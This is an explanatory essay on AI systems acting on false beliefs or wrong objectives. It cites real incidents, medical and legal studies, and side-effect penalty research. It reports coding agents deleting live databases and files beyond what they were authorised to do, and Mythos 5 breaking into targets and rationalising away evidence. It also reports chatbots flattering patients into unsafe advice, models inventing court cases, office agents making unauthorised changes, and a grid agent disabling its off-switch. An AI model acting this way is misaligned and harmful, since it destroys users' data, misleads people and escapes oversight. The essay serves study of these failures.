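Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the database. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete and reproduces Crane's confirmation, dated 27 April. The loss therefore lasted about three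 days, though it still disrupted rentals on Saturday. Neither account suggests that the agent knew about the off-site copies when it sent the command.

Crane complained that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. On either account, the agent's mistake would not have become a disaster without serious weaknesses in the systems around it. A later section covers permission limits and backups.

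Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing", and news coverage emphasized it.

But the model wrote the confession after the deletion, in answer to an accusing question. A language model writes replies that fit the conversation, and this conversation contained the command, the damage and the rules against destructive actions. We would expect the model to admit fluently to guessing in that context, whether or not it had ever considered which environments the command would affect. Its explanation may well be right, because it fits the command. Reasoning written before the deletion would be much better evidence, though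 even that can be biased, as the Mythos 5 record shows.

Anthropic's replays show how much such answers depend on how the model is asked. When asked whether it had permission, Opus 4.7 usually said it did. When then asked who exactly had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none, and in one exchange it also listed things it should not have done. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when the researchers told it that the note was private. An owner who asks an agent only once why it did something therefore gets just one of the answers it might have given.

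### Live data that looked disposable

Two later cases more closely resemble the invented example in which "orders_copy" is deleted. The accounts of both come from the developers' Reddit posts, which journalists then reported, and neither case has been independently investigated.

In late July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the database behind a personal website and let it run commands on its own. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), the agent used a tool that compares versions of a database's structure in a scratch database, which the tool empties first. The agent gave it the address of the live database, so the tool deleted all 22 tables. Antipov writes that the agent took the live database for a temporary one, but it might instead have known the database was live and misunderstood what the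 tool would do to it. Within minutes the agent stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done, in the words that became Antipov's title. According to the AI Incident Database, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

In September a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software for analysing stock options, working only on copies. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the live files. The agent wrote a script to clear out the old copy. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that the script protected the links but not the folders beneath them. It deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with the stored history that could have restored them. The developer admitted that he had not been backing up his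 work properly.

The agent in the September case had apparently understood its instructions and taken some care over the links, but it was wrong about what its own script would do when it reached them. In both cases, the agent reported the damage promptly.

### A sensor and a collision detector

Software can act on false information about its situation even if it doesn't use machine learning. One example is MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that followed fixed rules. If the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tail surface to push the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

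On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the error to a miscalibrated replacement part in its 2019 final report. The flight-control software, MCAS, responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The pilots pulled it back up and MCAS pushed it down again, more than twenty times, before the aircraft hit the sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same software brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report shows the left sensor jumping to about 75 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. MCAS had no rule for rejecting a reading that was absurd for an airliner climbing after takeoff.

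The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to this kind of error quickly and correctly, without testing how they would cope with the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. The revised software compares the readings from the two sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than a few degrees.

The robotaxi company Cruise used machine learning to help its cars perceive the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The car braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then made its worst error, wrongly classifying the event as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over and clear the road after a side collision, so it set off again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car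 dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, and suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. She survived with serious injuries.

In its recall notice to the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise blamed the collision-detection software and acknowledged that after some crashes the car should stay where it is. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, noted that the woman's legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras the whole time. It also judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what. Such a driver could have stayed put without diagnosing the collision any better than the car did.

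### The common pattern, and how common it is

In nearly all of these cases, information that could have exposed the error was already available to the system. The 737 MAX had a second sensor, Cruise's car had its side camera, and Mythos 5 had hundreds of pieces of output that its own copies could read correctly. The systems lacked a step that checked the belief against this information before acting on it, or one that stopped the action when the two conflicted.

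The steps that followed each false belief mostly went as designed, and this made things worse, because a system that is good at acting on its beliefs does more damage when one of them is false. Pushing the nose down is the right response to a stall, and pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side. An agent clearing out what really is a test copy should be quick and thorough.

Unlike the language models, MCAS could neither detect a faulty sensor reading nor rationalize it. Mythos 5 could notice that something was wrong, but it used much the same ability to explain the problem away. Boeing fixed MCAS by adding a comparison between sensors. It is less clear what engineers should add to a system that already makes such comparisons but finds reasons to dismiss the results.

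This evidence does not show how often AI systems act on false beliefs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends heavily on how often a test happened to combine an open connection with a target that the model could not reach or crack. Once the research model was in that position, it drew the wrong conclusion in three out of four replays. The count of six was also too low, because the first search had missed the January run. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no agents hacking third parties. Both searches were for break-ins, so they provide little evidence about agents that misread a folder.

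The deletions are even weaker evidence, because people post about losing 48,000 files but not about the many times an agent cleared out the right folder. Small losses may go unreported or unnoticed, so the true number could be higher than the reported one, even if the rate per task is tiny. Most of the cases here involve Claude, but that reflects who published and what became news as much as how the models compare. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Google's Antigravity tool, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, deleted a whole database in what the model later called an attempt to reset a password.

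After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration calculated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It could make this estimate because it knew roughly how many of the aircraft would fly and for how long. Nobody has published an equivalent estimate for coding agents. Such an estimate would have to start with how many destructive commands the agents run in a day and how many of those act on the wrong target.

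## Wrong advice that people follow

A chatbot that only answers questions does harm only when someone believes its mistakes and acts on them. Many people now ask chatbots for health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of US adults said they had done so in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

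AI advice causes harm only when it is wrong or incomplete, a person relies on it, and that person ends up worse off than they would have been without it. Most studies measure only the quality of the answers. A few also measure what people do with them, and hardly any track whether those people are harmed.

### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

Human experts who don't know something often hesitate, become vague or look it up, and other people learn to treat this as a warning. A language model can write about a drug just as smoothly when its facts are wrong as when they are right, so its readers lose a cue that works fairly well with people.

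A system's stated confidence could help people decide whether to follow its advice if it were reliable. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to judge how urgent psychiatric cases were and to rate their own confidence. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6 per cent were "high". The chatbots underrated 23 emergencies, all with high confidence.

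Good average calibration would not have been enough to expose those errors. A chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time and gives every answer a 95 per cent confidence rating is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the wrong answers. To do that, they would have to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

A confidence rating covers only what the answer contains. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about light bleeding in early pregnancy. It correctly tells her that this is common and often harmless, but does not mention that heavy bleeding or severe pain needs urgent care. She could check every sentence against a textbook and find nothing wrong. She would notice the omission only if she already knew what a complete answer includes, and then she would have had little reason to ask. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, reports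 that chatbots left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage and also recommended water for infants. The water advice is dangerous too, but a parent could discover that error by looking it up.

### Harmful recommendations in real cases

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured such omissions in the most detail, in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated how much harm each option would cause if it was wrong and the doctor did it, or if it was right and the doctor left it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

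The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 31 models from that year or slightly earlier. The worst model gave advice with at least one severe error in 22.2 per cent of cases, and the best in roughly one case in twelve. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6 per cent of the severe errors. The revised version, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), covered models as recent as GPT-5.5 and found severe errors in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, with omissions making up more than 80 per cent of them. Both the set of models and the grading had changed, so the higher maximum doesn't show that newer models are worse.

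The method accounts for some of the omissions. In the first version, omissions would have made up 63.9 per cent of the severe errors made by a program that picked options at random. Wu and colleagues also admit that their automated grader was strict, and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A doctor reading the same answer might have inferred the action.

A control that always recommended reassurance and nothing else made severe errors in more than a quarter of cases, which was worse than every model. Ten internal-medicine physicians also worked through 30 of the cases without AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest scored 19.2 points lower. The group was small, and they were generalists answering questions that another generalist had thought needed a specialist. Still, the comparison doesn't support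 the idea that a doctor would do better to ignore a good model.

The 2026 version tested this more directly. Wu and colleagues had 101 practising physicians write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and sent it fewer than two messages per case on average when they used it. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's.

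### When the person asking is not a doctor

Members of the public have less knowledge to check an answer against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems they might face at home. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

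When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 per cent of the time. People using those same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, which was only about 43 per cent of the time overall.

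Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, depending on the model, but users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of them were correct. The lists that users finally gave were hardly better, with 38.7 per cent correct. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

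Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People using these chatbots decided what to do about as well as people using their usual methods. Newer models may draw out missing details more reliably, but tests without people won't settle whether they do. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the scores went up and only weakly matched the real results.

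### Telling people to wait in an emergency

Most tests of newer chatbots have been on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The best-known result concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested the tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, and compared its answers with the urgency that three physicians had assigned. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did in 51.6 per cent of the emergencies. In one case, according to Digital Health Insights, it described signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation and then advised the patient to wait.

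Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6 per cent represents 33 of 64 answers to only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health had got one of the four wrong in their plain versions. They then gave the four cases to six other models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models underrated the urgency 17 per cent of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50 per cent of the time when they could answer freely. But all the free answers counted as misses had told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24–48 hours". Medical Economics reports that OpenAI also objected to the original test because it had forbidden follow-up questions, which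 the tool is meant to work through.

A later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 answers each to high-risk questions, ChatGPT underrated the urgency in 4, Gemini in 8 and Grok in 11. Like the ChatGPT Health result, these figures compare chatbots with a reference answer, so they don't show whether patients would have judged better alone. Bean's control group suggests that many would not, since people without a chatbot also tended to underestimate how serious their case was.

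Evidence from real patients is more reassuring, though thin. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found no study that reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a 2025 trial in which Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviewed 98 patients before their appointments while clinicians watched. The clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety. With only 98 patients, though, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be around 3 per cent, and patients who use a chatbot alone at home have no clinician watching.

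### Flattery is a different problem

Chatbots can also give bad advice even when they are able to give the right answer. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so a chatbot can learn to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users, and later said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

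To separate flattery from error, British researchers kept the medical facts the same and changed only what the patient wanted to hear. They tested five free chatbots in 700 simulated conversations about sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. According to Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* ("AI humours the patient"), the chatbots stuck to their correct advice to see a doctor in all 350 conversations where the patient was willing, but in only 225 of the 350 where the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests. In one scenario, the reluctant patient had already fallen asleep while driving, and the chatbots stuck to the correct advice only 32 per cent of the time.

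These chatbots had already recommended a medical assessment before the patient objected, so teaching them more about sleep apnoea would not have helped. The remedy is to change what training rewards. A chatbot that has learned to seek approval has a slightly wrong aim, so its bad advice is not strictly an honest mistake. Honest mistakes would remain even in a chatbot that never flattered anyone, and they need different remedies, such as better information or a habit of asking questions.

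A single answer may not show which problem caused it. When the cases in the ChatGPT Health study played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The tool may have been going along with the user, or it may have treated the reassurance as evidence of a mild illness, which reassurance sometimes is.

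### The man who replaced his salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is one of the few medical reports to trace an injury to a chatbot's advice. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

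His doctors never saw the conversation. From the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, which are now several generations old. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. If the man got a similar answer, the harm came mainly from what it left out, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. The doctors thought it very unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

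Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* says that ChatGPT told the man to make the swap, a stronger claim than the doctors could make. The same article describes a paper in *Nature Health* about why such cases are hard to investigate. Doctors record their advice in a patient's chart, and there are reporting systems for harmful drug effects, but a chatbot conversation may be visible only to the user and the company. The small number of published cases of injury is therefore weak evidence that injuries are rare.

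### Invented court cases

There is a much better record of lawyers relying on wrong answers, because the answers appear in court filings. Language models sometimes invent legal decisions, complete with plausible names and citations, and lawyers and people representing themselves have cited them in their arguments. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of rulings on this problem kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

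The list had 129 cases in the spring of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,545 on 4 June 2026, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The software vendor Vaquill counted 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, which means about five new entries a day since June. More people are using models and judges are looking harder, so the list could grow even if models invent cases no more often than they used to. The list also doesn't show how many filings used AI without trouble, or how often lawyers working without AI cite a case wrongly.

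Specialist legal tools can still give false answers, even though they look up real legal documents first. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or false content in 17 to 33 per cent of these tools' answers.

The damage in law is usually smaller than in medicine. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his request. Another judge complained that errors in AI-assisted briefs waste the time and money of the court and the other side.

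Courts catch invented cases because anyone with a legal database can look them up, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to do so. An omission is much harder to catch. If a chatbot overlooks the one real decision that would have won the case, the brief contains nothing false and the other side has no reason to mention the missing decision. The client may lose, and the case will never appear on Charlotin's list.

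## Side effects from ignorance and from a wrong objective

An agent carries out its own plans, unlike a chatbot that only gives advice, so an oversight in planning can directly cause damage. In the usual example, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water standing on the shortest route.

### Three causes of one broken vase

The robot may not have foreseen the breakage, perhaps because it took the vase for a fixture, or it may have foreseen it without knowing that anyone would mind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a robot observes the scratch it has made on a wall but does not know that the scratch is unwanted. A robot with either kind of ignorance could still be trying to do what its owner wants. But the robot may also have known everything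 relevant and driven on because its objective rewarded fast delivery and gave vases no weight. That robot has a misspecified objective, meaning a goal or reward that leaves out or distorts something its principal cares about.

One way to tell these robots apart is to supply the missing fact, change nothing else and see whether the robot acts differently. The first robot goes around the vase once it learns that it is about to break it. The robot that did not know anyone minded also goes around once it learns that the vase was a wedding present. The indifferent robot still takes the short route after learning both facts, because neither affects its reward. Anthropic's researchers used much the same test when they replayed the break-ins with an added statement that the target was real.

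The test can mislead in both directions. A robot may lack two facts, so that supplying only one changes nothing and makes it look indifferent. An indifferent robot may also go round the vase only because it learns that the broken pieces will puncture its tyres. The test is harder to interpret with language models, because telling a model that the owner loves the vase is hardly different from telling it to leave the vase alone. A model that then goes round the vase may simply be following the newest instruction.

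*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the vase as an example of a wrong objective and puts two other kinds of accident in separate classes. In the first, the designer can judge what is right, but it is impractical to do so every time. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and it cannot ask about every object. In the second, the objective is right but the system acts on faulty beliefs, as when a robot applies habits it learned in an office to a factory floor. The three robots would therefore fall roughly into three different classes, even though each broke the same vase. Other writers group these causes together. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a 2021 guide, describes side effects as things an AI does "by accident or indifference".

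The argument for blaming the objective is that a goal about one thing implicitly gives no value to anything else, so an agent pursuing it will accept a large disruption for a tiny gain. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and painted walls, and no designer can list everything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this formally, with a true reward too complex to write down exactly and an agent that optimises an approximation.

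### Two penalties for changing the world

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to be bad than good. However, "change" is hard to define. If the penalty measures distance from the starting state, the agent will resist every change, including changes other people make. A better penalty compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had stood still, but standing still can also cause harm if the agent is a robot holding up something heavy.

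Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

total reward = task reward − β × penalty

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline (the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its last step) and N is the number of possible states. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, in a world without chance, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all states, and the "max" makes it count only losses of reachability. The designer chooses β, the weight of the penalty.

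A grid with two rows of three squares shows how this works. The robot starts at the top left, its goal is at the top right, and the vase stands between them. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. Driving through the vase takes two moves and scores 48, while going around it along the bottom row takes four and scores 46. Without a penalty for breaking the vase, the robot breaks it to score two more points.

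The robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once it is broken, which makes eleven possible states. It can reach all eleven before the vase breaks but only six afterward, because it can't mend the vase. Breaking the vase therefore brings a penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45, while going around it brings none. With β at 10, the short route scores about 43.5 and the detour still scores 46, so the robot takes the detour. Any β above 4.4 would have the same effect.

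Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured lost opportunities in terms of goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which are extra goals that it need not pursue. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

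Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i, with later reward counted slightly less. It is calculated both for taking the action and for doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the total stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ plays the same role as β.

The auxiliary goals need not have anything to do with vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough. In the grid with eleven states, a random reward gives each state its own value, and the highest-valued state has a 5 in 11 chance of being one where the vase is intact. Breaking the vase makes that state permanently unreachable. With five random rewards, the chance that at least one of them loses its highest-valued state this way is about 95 per cent.

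Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent with the full penalty did none of these, partly because the penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. Disabling the off-switch leaves an agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

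The choice of baseline also matters. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, some agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, which kept a hungry person from eating it. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems. But a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent that spilled coffee in the car would receive no penalty for it.

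Computing relative reachability exactly is impractical outside small grids, because it requires comparing every pair of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary rewards with scores from separate overseers, such as smaller models.

### Effects that the agent does not predict

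Neither formula depends on whether anyone likes the vase, so both can protect it from a robot that is indifferent or does not know anyone minds. But the robot calculates the penalty from its own estimate of what its actions will do, so neither formula can protect the vase if the robot fails to foresee breaking it.

If the robot in the grid mistakes the vase for a pattern on the floor, it predicts that after driving over it, it will still be able to reach every state it could reach before. The two numbers in the formula are then equal, so the penalty is zero and the short route scores 48. Raising β from 10 to 10,000 makes no difference, because β multiplies zero.

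The experiments largely avoided this problem. Turner's planning agents had perfect models of their grids. Krakovna's agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and they learned the rest over 10,000 practice episodes, in which they could take irreversible actions and learn from the results. An agent assumed it could not get from one state to another until it had seen a way to do so, so it could not detect the loss of an option it had never discovered. A robot in a real house would have to learn that vases are fragile without breaking the owner's.

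Saisubramanian and colleagues make a similar criticism of several such methods, which assume that the agent's description of the world is detailed enough to show the change. Often it includes only what the agent needs for its task. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and caught it. The designers' tests had not revealed this problem before the product reached Asia. They also describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the information that they could edge forward to startle the birds, which engineers later added. Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that a side effect does not by itself show that a system has the wrong values.

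Saisubramanian and colleagues propose their own remedy, in which people tell the agent when it has caused an unwanted effect. The agent learns a penalty for the actions responsible, even if it cannot observe the effect itself, and then looks for a plan that avoids those actions without making its main task much harder. This can help all three robots, but often only after someone has noticed damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical effects because it prioritizes the task over avoiding side effects.

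### The stated reward as evidence

Another approach lets the robot doubt its instructions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about the reward the designer really has in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they were thinking of:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k × V)

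V is the true reward earned by the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training, and k measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable true reward from the stated one.

In the grid, suppose the owner would count a broken vase as a loss of either 20 points or nothing, and the robot initially assigns these equal probability. The designer wrote a reward that ignores breakage, but could have written one that penalises it. If the training room had no vase, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour there, so the designer's choice gives no evidence about whether the owner cares about vases. The robot should therefore still consider the two possibilities equally likely. It should go round the vase, because going round loses two points and driving through has an even chance of losing 20.

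If the training room did have a vase, its omission from the reward is evidence that the designer did not care about it. A designer who cared would have valued the behaviour produced by the careless reward at 28 points, and the behaviour produced by a more careful one at 46. With k at 0.2, such a designer would write the careless reward less than 3 per cent of the time, whereas a designer who did not care would write it about 60 per cent of the time. The robot should therefore put the chance that the vase matters at about 4 per cent, and if it maximises its expected score it will drive through. Krakovna and colleagues point out this weakness. Inverse reward design helps when the designer never considered a situation, but it assumes that the stated reward was right for the training environment.

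Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated landscape. The designer had planned for dirt and grass, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava. Their robot considered a range of plausible true rewards and chose the route with the best worst-case result across them. In the simpler versions, it reliably avoided the lava that a robot following the stated reward might cross. It also did well in a harder version with raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It did worse when it relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

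The robot avoided the lava because it was unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also works only if the robot's list of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. Within those limits, it reduces the problem of a wrong objective to one of missing knowledge. A robot that treats its stated reward as evidence will go around the vase once it learns that someone would mind it being broken, while a robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to.

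### What good intent adds

In the introduction to his 2020 sequence *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, Stuart Armstrong asks how familiar alignment problems look to an AI that has good intentions but is ignorant, and whether this suggests ways to make AI safer. The problems include distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those in its training, and Goodhart problems, where a measure stops being a good guide once a system optimises for it.

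This approach shows why good intent helps protect the vase even when the robot doesn't know that the vase matters. A well-intentioned robot has a reason to find out. It can notice that people walk carefully around the vase, or ask whether anyone would mind if it broke. If its owner tells it that the vase matters, it can infer that the lamp probably does too. An indifferent robot could observe the same things, but it would have no reason to use them to protect the vase.

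Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper on mistakes and misalignment, liked the sequence. He often responds to a possible AI safety problem by asking why humans don't have the same problem, or how they have solved it. He thought the sequence made it plausible that, with enough caution, many of these problems would not be very serious for a well-intentioned AI, even if it had very little information, found it hard to communicate with people or used the wrong concepts.

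A robot can be cautious by slowing down near objects it does not recognise. But even a well-intentioned robot has no particular reason to slow down near a vase that it confidently mistakes for a pattern on the floor. It could treat every patch of floor as possibly fragile, but then it would rarely deliver a box.

### Seven collisions and one small road

A system can also fail to foresee an effect even when it already has the numbers it needs. In one hypothetical incident report, written to ask whether every undesired behaviour counts as misalignment, seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road leading away from a ski resort. A navigation app starts sending drivers down a county road that is about 19 miles shorter than the next best route and has a listed capacity of 400 vehicles an hour.

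The app checks that the traffic it diverts does not exceed the road's capacity, but it checks each collision separately. The diverted drivers happen to be spread almost evenly across all seven collisions. The app can therefore send 400 vehicles an hour down the county road for each collision without failing the check, or 2,800 in total. Over two hours, 5,000 vehicles turn onto a road that can carry 800 in that time. The county road has no phone reception, so the app does not detect the resulting traffic jam and keeps sending cars. The jam grows to 14 miles, and hundreds of people spend the night stranded in the snow.

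If someone had given the app the combined figure, its existing check would have stopped the diversions at 400 an hour, so under the missing-fact test the overcrowding resulted from ignorance. But the app already had all seven counts and had failed to add them up. It is hard to say whether it lacked a fact or the skill to draw a conclusion from the facts it had.

The test gives a different result for the snow. The county road received little winter maintenance. Nothing in the report suggests that the app gave any weight to the danger of getting stranded, so even with this information and the addition corrected, it might still have sent 400 vehicles an hour onto that road in winter. The company's tests had also missed the problem, because users tried each recent change to the app separately and most of them liked each one.

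### Side effects in office work

Researchers have begun to measure side effects in language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers defined which changes the user had authorised, and a program compared these with what the agent changed. In one task, the user wants to move a meeting, and the agent must not send unrequested invitations to the outside partners attending. In another, the user wants to answer a customer's email about an outage, and the agent must not also comment on the internal ticket.

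The agents achieved the user's goal in 89.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Unauthorised changes were most common when the request was ambiguous, such as when a user asked the agent to forward an email and two emails fitted the description. The agents had been instructed to ask the user in such cases, but they made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks. On the other tasks, they made unauthorised changes in 8.4 per cent of runs.

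These figures measure whether changes were permitted, not whether they caused harm. An extra comment on an internal ticket might bother nobody. The overall rate falls to 7.6 per cent if only changes visible outside the organisation are counted. Three people checked a sample of the changes, reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and agreed with the program on 72 of those.

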